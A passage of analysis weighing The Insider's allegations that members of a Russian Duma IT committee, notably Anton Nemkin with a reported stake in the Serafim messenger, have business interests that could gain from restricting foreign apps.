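The Insider also alleges that most of the committee's members have undisclosed business interests and that some hope to profit from restrictions on foreign apps. Its most relevant example is Anton Nemkin, a former security service officer. It says he and his closest relatives own IT companies that created Serafim, a Russian messenger, and links him to a cryptocurrency exchange, Vladex. It also says relatives of another member, Vyacheslav Petrov, control an IT business in which he has an interest. The article includes no reply to these claims from Nemkin, Petrov or Boyarsky. Its claims about other members mostly concern industries such as drinks and property development, which the committee does not regulate.

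If the claim about Serafim is right, the conflict of interest is serious. A deputy with a stake in a Russian messenger gains when the state restricts WhatsApp and Telegram, and his committee considers the laws on communications. Russian law allows deputies to own shares but not to run businesses. Outsiders can't easily check deputies' holdings because the Duma has published its members' financial declarations only in aggregate since 2023.

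But the government's backing for Max also puts Serafim at a disadvantage. The Insider therefore has stronger evidence that a member had a motive than that he got a result. It doesn't name any company in the committee's field that Boyarsky owns. As chair, though, he sets the agenda that colleagues with such interests would vote on.
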